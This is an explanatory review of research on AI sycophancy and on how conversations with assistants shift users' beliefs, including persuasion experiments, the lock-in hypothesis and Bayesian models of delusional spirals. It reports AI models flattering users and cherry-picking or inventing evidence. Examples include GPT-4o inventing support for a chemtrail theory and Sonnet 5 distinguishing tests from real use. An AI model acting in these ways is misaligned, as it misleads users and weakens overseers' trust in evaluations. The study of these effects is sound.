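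Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the answer depends on the kind of sycophancy. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already shifted towards an answer suggested alongside the question, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But base models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected to them. Every version with further training gave way to objections more often than its base model, including versions trained only on example answers.

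The two studies may differ on base models, which gave way most often in Yang and colleagues' test, because they used different objections. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals with reasons and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues asked only "Are you sure?" A base model may give way easily to an argument but hardly at all to mere displeasure. Giving way to displeasure is closer to what people usually mean by sycophancy, and models seem to learn it after the base stage.

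Neither study rules out an effect of user approval. Both examine open models, so they can't show what a thumbs-up signal did to GPT-4o. Approval could also influence a model through the example answers used to train it. OpenAI says people or existing models write its example answers, and an existing model may already have learned from ratings.

Automated judges are another possible source of sycophancy. Companies sometimes have a language model score replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write such criteria for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness, that their earlier screening had linked to sycophancy. They didn't mention agreement in the request, yet the criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

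They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with criteria that either emphasised each value or favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasised values and 36.9% with their opposites. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 but was still small, and with 20 randomly chosen values the effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The third part of the study is the experiment with user profiles described earlier. The three parts measure different things, so their results can't be used to rank the causes.

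### The lock-in hypothesis

Later models also learn from what people write, including what they write after talking to an assistant. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* proposes that this feedback can lock in a belief across a whole population, making it dominant and hard to dislodge even if it is false. Models learn what people believe and repeat it to them, people become more confident in it, and their writing and ratings train the next model.

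In the paper's mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making new, imperfect measurements and also hears an estimate from an AI that combines everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence. If trust is high enough, this confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount of evidence at each step, so early errors end up outweighing everything people learn later.

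The threshold weight of 0.1 given earlier applies when 100 people share the AI. With a single user, the product of the two weights must exceed 1, so at least one side has to give the other's views more weight than its own. The result also assumes that nobody realises the AI is repeating their own views, and that people never talk to each other.

To simulate the process in text, the researchers had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions on four contentious topics from Reddit, and also an authority that summarised everyone's views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about real people, because one small model played every part and was told how much to trust the authority.

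*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also tests two predictions on a year of WildChat conversations. The first is that the range of ideas in users' messages narrows over time. The range of ideas about morality, politics and religion narrowed among GPT-4 users but widened among GPT-3.5 users. The second is that the trend in this range turns downward when a new version of the model arrives. This happened on the main measure of diversity at all three version changes the researchers could study. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed the same way, but only two results were statistically significant.

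A new version might change what people ask about because it is better at some tasks or has a different tone. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know why the drops occurred, and they could not check whether the new versions had learned from messages that earlier versions had influenced. People can also discuss a narrower range of ideas without believing anything false. The study therefore gives a clear account of how lock-in could happen, but little evidence that it is happening.

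Experiments that mix people and AI give some reason to doubt that diversity must collapse. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups repeatedly revised stories. Groups of only AI models lost diversity, while mixed groups balanced diversity and creativity better. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), a large online study of story writing and hypothesis generation, more varied AI agents helped preserve the range of ideas. Neither study tests the slow loop, which would require training new models on what the participants wrote.

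*The Lock-in Hypothesis* names two forces that could prevent lock-in. People check facts, and models can gain abilities from sources other than human opinion. A model that learns mathematics from problems with checkable answers, for example, gets no reward for repeating a popular mistake.

### Training against sycophancy

Developers can also penalise agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop optimisation from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the example of complaints about colleagues, subtracting 0.2 from the score of each agreeable reply would cancel its advantage and keep agreement at its original 20%, however strong the optimisation. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply agrees only by what it leaves out. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their version of the penalty in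 training.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and allow behavioural problems to block a release even when users liked the model. In the system card released with Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but that excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies, which it calls "wet blanket" responses, had become slightly more common. This result illustrates the risk that training against sycophancy can make an assistant needlessly negative.

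Newer models also seem better at recovering from an earlier model's mistakes. In an account of its work on users' wellbeing, Anthropic reports that it had models continue conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. The older Opus 4.1 handled 36% of these conversations appropriately, Sonnet 4.5 handled 73%, and Opus 4.5 handled 91%. Outside the company, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with no information about the user and measured rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.2% to 47.9%, with some Claude models near the low end. Evidently, developers can train an assistant that people will want to use without making it widely sycophantic.

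Better test scores may still overstate progress. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, although this had only modest effects on its behaviour. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, adding ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on standard tests but hardly reduced its harmful encouragement of susceptible users.

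## How do conversations with an assistant change users' beliefs?

A user and an assistant who disagree at first may come to agree within a month through persuasion, hardening or joint drift. In persuasion, the user moves towards the assistant's view. In hardening, the assistant adopts the user's view and the user becomes surer of it. In joint drift, both arrive at a view that neither held at the start.

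The table gives an invented example of each, using the schoolteacher and the colleague who leaves her with the photocopying. The numbers show, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely the teacher thinks a claim is to be true and how likely the assistant's replies make it sound, before and after a month of conversations.

| | Claim | Teacher | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | He does it on purpose | 60 → 45 | 40 → 40 |
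| Hardening | He does it on purpose | 60 → 80 | 40 → 75 |
| Joint drift | The head teacher put him up to it | 10 → 60 | 0 → 55 |

The gap shrinks to 5 points in every row, so a researcher who measured only the gap could not tell the rows apart. The researcher would also need the teacher's ratings from before and after the month, and the assistant's answers with an empty context and with her history in the context. If the assistant's answer hardly changes while her rating moves towards it, she has been persuaded. In hardening and joint drift, both parties change and her rating ends up outside the range between the two starting points. To tell those two apart, the researcher also needs to know what she believed at the start and who first brought up each new claim. A comparison group that talks to an assistant about something else would help rule out other causes, such as a bad term at school.

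### Political persuasion

Persuasion is the easiest of the three to study, because researchers can tell an assistant what to argue and measure how far people move. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after talking to a model for about nine minutes. Two versions of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 and 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

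A month after one short conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its immediate effect on people's beliefs remained. A shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

Facts and evidence seemed to account for most of the persuasive effect. Models told to provide information were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could, and models told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than either group. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

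Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1. Memory profiles can make an assistant agree with its user more often, but this result suggests that they don't make it much better at changing the user's mind. However, months of conversation might reveal more useful information about a person than a short questionnaire, and the experiments didn't test this.

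In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. Relative to that group, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and AI by about 12.9. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a person.

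The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54 and took them about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

In both studies, the researchers told the AI to argue for a position chosen in advance. Assistants seldom get such an instruction in ordinary use, so these effects show how much an assistant can change a user's beliefs, but they are probably larger than is typical.

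### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs. People who believed a conspiracy theory explained it in their own words, and GPT-4 Turbo answered with evidence against that version of it. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Conversations about the conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the effect lasted at least two months. They also reduced belief in other conspiracy theories.

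*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that a coding error had added extra rows to the published dataset, and that the analysis hadn't applied the screening rules as the paper described. Costello and his co-authors had reported the problems themselves. Their corrected analysis, with data released in September 2026, covers 2,044 people and gives almost the same result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the findings in two experiments of their own. The errors therefore give little reason to doubt the main finding.

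Similar conversations also reduce belief in political falsehoods. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Talking to an AI that checked their claims reduced their confidence in them more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong did. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information, which is another sign that evidence matters more than knowledge of the person.

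An assistant seems able to correct users while being warm towards them. In an interview published by To Vima, Rand describes experiments, not yet written up, in which affirming and neutral chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs equally well. A condescending chatbot did somewhat worse, but only when people knew they were talking to an AI.

Conversations with an assistant can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o (814 people), belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. The two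 effects were not significantly different in size, so on average the model had no clear advantage when it argued for the truth.

Large changes in belief, however, were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. In another of the experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. People still preferred the chatbot that misled them. They found it more collaborative and thought its arguments were better, probably because they already found the theory partly credible and the chatbot confirmed their judgement.

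One participant began 49% confident that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's messages grew from tentative worry to a call for people to stand up to those in power, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. This was persuasion, because the researchers had fixed the model's position before the first message. Without knowing the assistant's starting position, a reader of the transcript could not distinguish this from joint drift, in which each side encourages the other.

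A second conversation then rebutted the false claims, and this participant's confidence dropped to 10%. On average, such corrections left people slightly less convinced than they had been at the start. But the corrections came immediately, and participants were also told that the first chatbot had deceived them. A belief that someone has held for months, and perhaps acted on, could be much harder to correct.

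Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also tested instructing the model to use only accurate arguments. This reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, but barely changed how well it reduced belief in them. The more recent GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Whether persuasion corrects or misleads people depends a great deal on how developers train and instruct the assistant.

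### When the assistant takes the user's side

To study how beliefs harden, researchers give people an assistant that agrees with them. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, did this in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants reported their views before talking to a chatbot, such as how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to different chatbots.

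Attitude extremity is the distance between someone's opinion and the middle of the scale. If, on a scale from 0 to 100, a supporter of gun control moves from 70 to 80 and an opponent moves from 30 to 20, their average support is still 50, but each person's extremity has risen from 20 to 30. A persuasion study that measured only average opinion would find no effect.

Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and tended to regard them as unbiased.

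Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation drove people's enjoyment. An assistant could therefore stop flattering its users and still harden their views by giving them only facts that support their side. The finding fits the persuasion experiments, in which information also accounted for most of the persuasive effect.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a nonpolitical experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Some received examples chosen to fit their current guess. Others received random sequences that followed the true rule. These sequences often contradicted their guess, and this group was more likely to discover the rule. A third group of 105 participants talked to an ordinary GPT model with no instruction to agree. Their confidence rose by an average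 of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds, a small effect (d = 0.24), but the changes varied so widely that many of them must have become less confident. The paper also includes a mathematical analysis of how selected evidence would affect a perfectly rational user, which does not show how real users behave.

### Judging one's own conduct

An assistant's agreement can also change how people see their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that, across 11 models, assistants affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit forum had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models still sided with that person in 51% of cases.

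Three experiments tested how sycophancy affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a single reply, either sycophantic or in line with the forum's verdict. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial assistants did. The table shows sycophancy's effects, measured on seven-point scales.

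| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The live chat produced the smallest effects but is the most informative, because people discussed their own lives. After the sycophantic chat, people were about 10% less willing to take steps towards repair, such as apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.75 to −0.22).

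Neither a warmer tone nor labelling the reply as AI-generated significantly changed these judgements. People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues also report that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. The schoolteacher would then get weeks of advice that hardly mentioned her colleague's reasons.

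The comparison had no group without advice, and participants rated themselves only after reading or talking, so some of the difference may have arisen because the other chatbot made people doubt themselves. No one independently judged the real conflicts either, so some people who felt more in the right may have been correct.

Like Rathje and colleagues, the researchers fixed each chatbot's behaviour in advance. These results and the experiments on context and memory support both halves of hardening, but they don't show that each half reinforces the other.

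### A measured bias loop

Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) comes closer to measuring a whole feedback loop, though not with a conversational assistant. Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

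The researchers then used these answers to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The network chose "more sad" for 65% of new arrays. The same kind of network had shown no such bias when trained on the correct answers, so the bias came from the people and the network amplified it.

Next, a new group judged the faces. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they chose "more sad" 50% of the time. Then, for each array, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and had a chance to change theirs. Their initial answers became steadily more biased, reaching 61% "more sad" by the final block. They gave these answers before seeing the network's response to that array, so they were learning the bias and not merely copying individual answers.

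When Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people, the bias didn't grow. A second group that studied the first group's answers was no more biased than the first, and a third group that then saw the second group's answers showed no significant change from its own baseline. Participants also changed their answers less often when they disagreed with a person (11% of disagreements) than when they disagreed with the network (33%).

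The difference seems to have two causes. The first is that networks exploit regularities in their training data, and a slight bias becomes more useful for prediction when the data are noisy. In an extreme test, the researchers trained a network on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". Because the faces didn't help predict the answers, the network answered "more sad" every time. The second cause is people's expectations, since their bias rose to only 55% when they believed that the network was another person.

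The effect can also be beneficial. In a different task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while one that overestimated by about 25 points pushed their estimates up by about 2. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had equal influence relative to people's starting points. People may therefore not notice how a biased assistant affects them.

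This experiment is an incomplete model of a user and an assistant. The network learned from one group's answers and then biased different people, whose own answers never went back into it. This resembles the slow influence of training on later users more than it resembles the schoolteacher's conversations. The last group also ended at 61%, short of the network's 65%, so these people moved towards a fixed source. The bias had grown beyond the original human level during training, before they took part.

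### Do opinions across a population become more alike?

Persuasion could narrow the range of opinions in a population, while hardening could widen it. Suppose four people's opinions on an issue are 20, 40, 60 and 80. The table shows what happens if each person moves a fifth of the way towards a shared assistant's position, or if a mirroring assistant leaves each person a fifth further from the midpoint.

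| | Four people's opinions | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Assistant argues for 50 | 26, 42, 58, 74 | 50 | 48 |
| Assistant argues for 80 | 32, 48, 64, 80 | 56 | 48 |
| Assistant mirrors each person | 14, 38, 62, 86 | 50 | 72 |

An assistant that argues for the same position with everyone narrows the range of users' beliefs, whether or not that position is moderate. An assistant that mirrors each user's views widens the range without changing the average belief. If some conversations persuade users and others harden their existing views, the range could stay the same while many people change their minds.

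The experiments support each of these possibilities under the conditions tested, but they can't show which one dominates in everyday use. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a politically balanced set of issues, and the debaters in the 2026 study picked the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, so neither study shows which positions assistants favour in ordinary use. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and warn that this could create AI "echo chambers". If people can choose or adjust their assistants, that preference would favour divergence. Evidence from real use is mixed, as *The Lock-in Hypothesis* found opposite trends in diversity among GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 users.

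Opinion can become more accurate as it becomes more uniform, as when fewer people believe that the Moon landings were faked. A narrower range of opinion is more worrying on questions where the evidence is uncertain or people's values differ, because a mistake or slant in one widely used assistant could reach a large share of the population.

### Beliefs over repeated conversations

Most experiments end soon after a single conversation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied 1,035 people who talked to a model with a hidden aim and found that their beliefs shifted by about 16 points on average, in one direction or the other. It measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation, so it doesn't show how long the shifts lasted.

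A few recent studies follow the same people across several conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026) introduces a dataset of more than 30,000 turns from persuasive conversations with 770 Italian adults, who took part in four waves. It includes measures of persuasion from every session. These data are close to what is needed to see whether an early change in belief grows, fades or levels off, but because the conversations were designed to persuade, they can't show how often an ordinary assistant would have the same effect.

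*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people as they used personalised and other chatbots over several sessions. With every version, participants felt closer to the chatbot over time and chose to tell it more about themselves. Greater disclosure would give an assistant more to reflect back, and closeness might make its replies more influential. But the study doesn't establish that either closeness or disclosure caused the other, and neither is a measure of what people believe about the world. Nor is social satisfaction, which researchers measured in a three-week study of chatbot use.

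*Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that researchers still need ways to test how people update their beliefs as they talk to chatbots over time. People usually adjust to a conversational partner by estimating what the partner knows and means. It is unclear whether they do the same with an assistant whose replies also depend on hidden instructions and what its training rewarded.

In the two-variable model, the frequency of conversations matters because a change in belief has less time to fade between frequent ones. Suppose that 40% of a change survives for a month, as in the political experiments, and that it fades at a steady rate. About 97% then survives from one day to the next. If the assistant's side fades equally slowly, a belief discussed once a month grows only if the combined coupling, √(b₁b₂), is above 0.6. If the user discusses it every day, the threshold is 0.03. These thresholds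 are only illustrative, since friends, news and second thoughts also affect real beliefs. Still, an influence too weak to detect in a single session could matter for someone who discusses the same grievance every day.

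## Could an agreeable assistant mislead a perfectly rational user?

People in these experiments might have changed their minds because they reason badly, for instance because they enjoy agreement or don't check what they hear. In February 2026, Kartik Chandra and colleagues at MIT and the University of Washington asked whether someone without these weaknesses could be misled. They modelled a user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. In their simulations, a sycophantic chatbot often made her almost certain of something false, even though she reasoned perfectly, because she started from a false assumption about the chatbot.

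### One round of conversation

The user wants to know whether a claim, such as "vaccines are dangerous", is true. In the model the claim is false, and she starts out 50% confident in it. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her belief. If she is 70% confident in the claim, she says she believes it 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each independently points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the false claim with probability 2/5.
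3. The bot chooses what to tell her.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the bot chooses the response that best supports the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. Chandra and colleagues studied two kinds of sycophantic bot. An inventing bot can misreport a fact to agree with the user, while a factual bot can only choose which true fact to report.

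Suppose the day's news includes a study that finds no link between vaccines and autism, and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If a user says she is worried about the flu shot, a factual sycophant tells her about the allergic reaction. A sycophant that makes things up might tell her that the study found a link. Both would have supported her if she had said vaccines were safe, so neither is trying to turn her against them.

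Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user becomes at least 99% confident in a false claim within 100 rounds.

### From 50% to 99% in twelve replies

The naive user assumes that the bot always reports a fact chosen at random. She therefore thinks a reply supporting the claim is 1.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false (0.6/0.4). Each supporting reply multiplies her odds that the claim is true by 1.5, and each contrary reply divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she is about 77% confident in the claim after hearing three more supporting replies than contrary ones, 92% after six more, and 99.2% after twelve more.

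This rarely happens with an honest bot. Only 40% of its replies support the false claim, so the chance that they ever outnumber the opposing replies by twelve is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%.

A factual bot that always cherry-picks is more dangerous. Both facts support the false claim 16% of the time and both support the truth 36% of the time, which leaves the bot no choice. In the remaining 48% of rounds, the facts disagree and the bot picks the one that fits her stated opinion. If q is her belief in the false claim, the probability that a reply supports it is therefore

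0.16 + 0.48q

When q is 0.5, the chance of a misleading reply is 40%, the same as for an honest bot. The chance rises above 50% once q passes about 0.71, and replies then tend to take the user further from the truth. At lower values of q, they tend to bring her back towards it. If q starts at 0.5, three more misleading replies than truthful ones are enough to push it past 0.71.

Chandra and colleagues don't report this tipping point, but it follows from their rules, as do the other figures in the table. For each bot, the table shows the tipping point and the share of naive users who would become 99% sure of the false claim if the conversation had no time limit.

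| Sycophancy rate π | Inventing bot, tipping point | Inventing bot, users misled | Factual bot, tipping point | Factual bot, users misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.8% | none | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9% | none | 2% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 31% | 92% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 44% | 76% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 71% | 15% |

Where there is no tipping point, replies favour the truth on average whatever she believes, and only an unlucky run can mislead her.

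### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. These results come from simulation, though the work is sometimes described as a proof, as in The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*.

The inventing bot caused significantly more spirals among naive users than an honest bot did, even at a sycophancy rate of 0.1. At a rate of 1, half the users spiralled. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated this part of the study with 50-round conversations and found spirals in 44.5% of runs at a rate of 0.8 and 50.6% at a rate of 1. The factual bot misled fewer naive users, but still significantly more than an honest bot did.

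Invented facts can mislead people without any sycophancy, so Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that made up random replies regardless of what the user said. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic inventing bot at every rate above zero. The random bot's invented replies influence the user's opinions but don't depend on them, so the extra spirals with the sycophantic bot must come from the loop in which opinions and replies influence each other.

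The researchers then modeled an informed user, who knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often. She begins by treating every rate of sycophancy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then learns about the bot and the claim together as the conversation goes on. Her risk of a spiral was at most about 1.5%, whichever bot she talked to. In Konigsberg's shorter conversations with an inventing bot, the risk was below 0.2%.

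### Why moderate sycophancy fools an informed user more

Informed users had spirals significantly more often with the inventing bot than with an honest bot at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5. Spirals became less common again at rates of 0.6 and above.

Suppose the user knows that the inventing bot's sycophancy rate is 0.5. When she states an opinion, the bot agrees 80% of the time if she is right and 70% of the time if she is wrong. Each agreeing reply is weak evidence and multiplies her odds of being right by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. She would need 35 agreeing replies in a row to go from 50% to 99% confidence. At a sycophancy rate of 1, agreement is not evidence, and she should ignore it.

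In the simulations, the user has to work out for herself how sycophantic the bot is. This is easy if the bot is extremely sycophantic, because it also agrees when she occasionally voices the opposite opinion. A moderately sycophantic bot contradicts her often enough to seem fairly honest. If a few early contradictions happen to make it look more honest than it is, she gives its later agreement too much weight.

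The factual bot is harder to detect. Even at a sycophancy rate of 1, it contradicts the user in 36% of the rounds in which she states the false view, because both facts in those rounds count against that view, whereas an inventing bot at the same rate never contradicts her. Chandra and colleagues found that the factual bot misled informed users more often than the inventing bot, and that the risk kept rising with the sycophancy rate. Preventing a bot from inventing facts therefore helps a trusting user much more than a wary one.

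### A comparison with Bayesian persuasion

Konigsberg describes Chandra and colleagues' model as an application of Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about influencing a rational person by controlling what she learns. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor has to report the full result of an investigation but can choose its design. The best design for the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows how the prosecutor chose the design.

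But she isn't deceived. When the result is incriminating, she thinks the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and half of those defendants are. When it isn't, she is correctly certain that the defendant is innocent. Her average belief in guilt is still 30%. Evidence can change what a rational person does, but if she understands where it comes from, she will be wrong only as often as her confidence implies.

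The informed user has the same protection. Because she starts at 50% and allows for every sycophancy rate, Bayes' rule limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood to at most 1 in 99, averaged over those rates. The result for informed users is therefore less surprising than it first sounds, since someone who is 99% sure should sometimes be wrong. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small risk matters at scale, quoting OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

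The naive user has no such protection, because she is wrong about her source. Suppose she talks to a fully sycophantic bot that makes things up, about a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. When she is 99% sure of her answer, she will be wrong half the time.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reaches a similar conclusion with a slightly different bot, which makes up evidence as if the user's stated view were true. Suppose a user is 60% confident in a claim. She states it 60% of the time, and the evidence then supports it with probability 0.6. When she states the opposite, the evidence supports the claim with probability 0.4. Overall, the evidence supports the claim 52% of the time, which raises her confidence to 69%. The other 48% of the time, her confidence falls to 50%. Her average confidence afterward is exactly 60%, the same as before.

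Across many perfectly rational users of an agreeable assistant, the average belief in a claim stays the same, but individuals become more certain, some correctly and others wrongly. This happens whether or not the claim is true, because the assistant's replies don't depend on its truth.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model assumes the user initially gives the false claim a 50% chance of being true, which suits an open question better than an outlandish belief. If she began at 12%, either bot would eventually mislead her less than 0.1% of the time, even at a sycophancy rate of 1. If she began at 77%, the risk with the factual bot would rise to 57%. The model can explain how an existing suspicion grows stronger, but not how someone comes to suspect something she would once have dismissed.

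A single yes-or-no question also limits the bot to supporting or opposing a claim the user already has in mind. It can't introduce a new idea, as it can in joint drift, by suggesting to the schoolteacher that the head encouraged her colleague to leave her the photocopying. Real beliefs also support one another, so accepting one claim may make the next seem more plausible.

The benefit of restricting a bot to facts depends heavily on how many facts it can choose from. Chandra and colleagues used two per round to keep the simulation simple. If the bot drew ten, at least one would support the false claim 99.4% of the time, and the tipping point would fall from 71% to just over 50%. The factual bot would then be almost as dangerous to a naive user as one that makes things up. An assistant that searches the web usually has far more than two facts to choose from.

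More reliable facts have the opposite effect. If each of the two facts pointed towards the truth more than about 71% of the time, both would do so in more than half of all rounds, so even a bot that always cherry-picked would have to report a fact pointing towards the truth more often than not. Spirals should therefore be less likely on questions where good evidence is easy to find and nearly all of it points the same way.

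In the model, the user also gets new, independent facts in every round. A real assistant may repeat the same study in different words, and a rational user shouldn't count it twice. On private matters, the assistant may have no independent facts. If the teacher treats her assistant's agreement about her colleague as a second opinion, she counts her own evidence twice, as the people in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* do.

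In the model, the bot is the user's only source. If she also learns one randomly chosen fact from elsewhere for every reply from a factual bot with a sycophancy rate of 1, the tipping point rises from 71% to 92%. With two outside facts per reply, it disappears. Outside sources help only if she doesn't choose them to suit her opinion and if she keeps consulting them as she becomes more certain.

The user is also safer than many real people because she is assumed to state each opinion in proportion to her belief, so when she is 60% confident, she argues the other side 40% of the time. Most people would probably state the view they lean towards. If she did that with the same factual bot, her long-run risk of a spiral would rise from about 15% to 27%, because the bot would reinforce her view as soon as she leaned towards it.

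Sycophancy is also harder to detect when the user always states the same view. Suppose an inventing bot agrees with an informed user 68% of the time. She would expect this rate if she were right and the bot's sycophancy rate were 0.2, but also if she were wrong and its sycophancy rate were about 0.47. She could not tell which was true from any number of further replies to the same opinion. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) suggests starting several separate conversations from a neutral position, with a slight lean each time. If the evidence changes with the lean, the bot may be sycophantic.

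### Models with changing feedback and other people

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* replaces the separate rounds with continuous change. Its variable H is the logarithm of the odds the user gives to a false view, so H is zero when the user thinks the view is 50% likely to be true. One force pulls H back towards the user's usual belief, while feedback from the assistant pushes it away from zero. The strength of the feedback, a, is the assistant's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. As in the two-variable model, there is no trap if either factor is zero.

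For a user with no prior leaning and a fixed level of outside evidence, the equation can be written as

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H − E

Here r is the strength of the pull back to her usual belief, and E is the strength of genuine evidence against the false view. Without evidence, the user settles at 50% if a is below 2r. Above 2r, 50% becomes unstable, and even a slight lean grows until she settles on one side or the other. With r = 0.5, she ends up at about 17% or 83% when a is 1.5, and at about 10% or 90% when a is 2.

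Ghosh and colleagues find that strong enough evidence can reverse a false belief. In this example, E has to exceed 0.33 when a is 1.5 and 0.90 when a is 2, so a modest increase in feedback nearly triples the evidence she needs. If the bot cherry-picks facts, its evidence always favours her current view, so the feedback gets stronger the more she trusts its sources.

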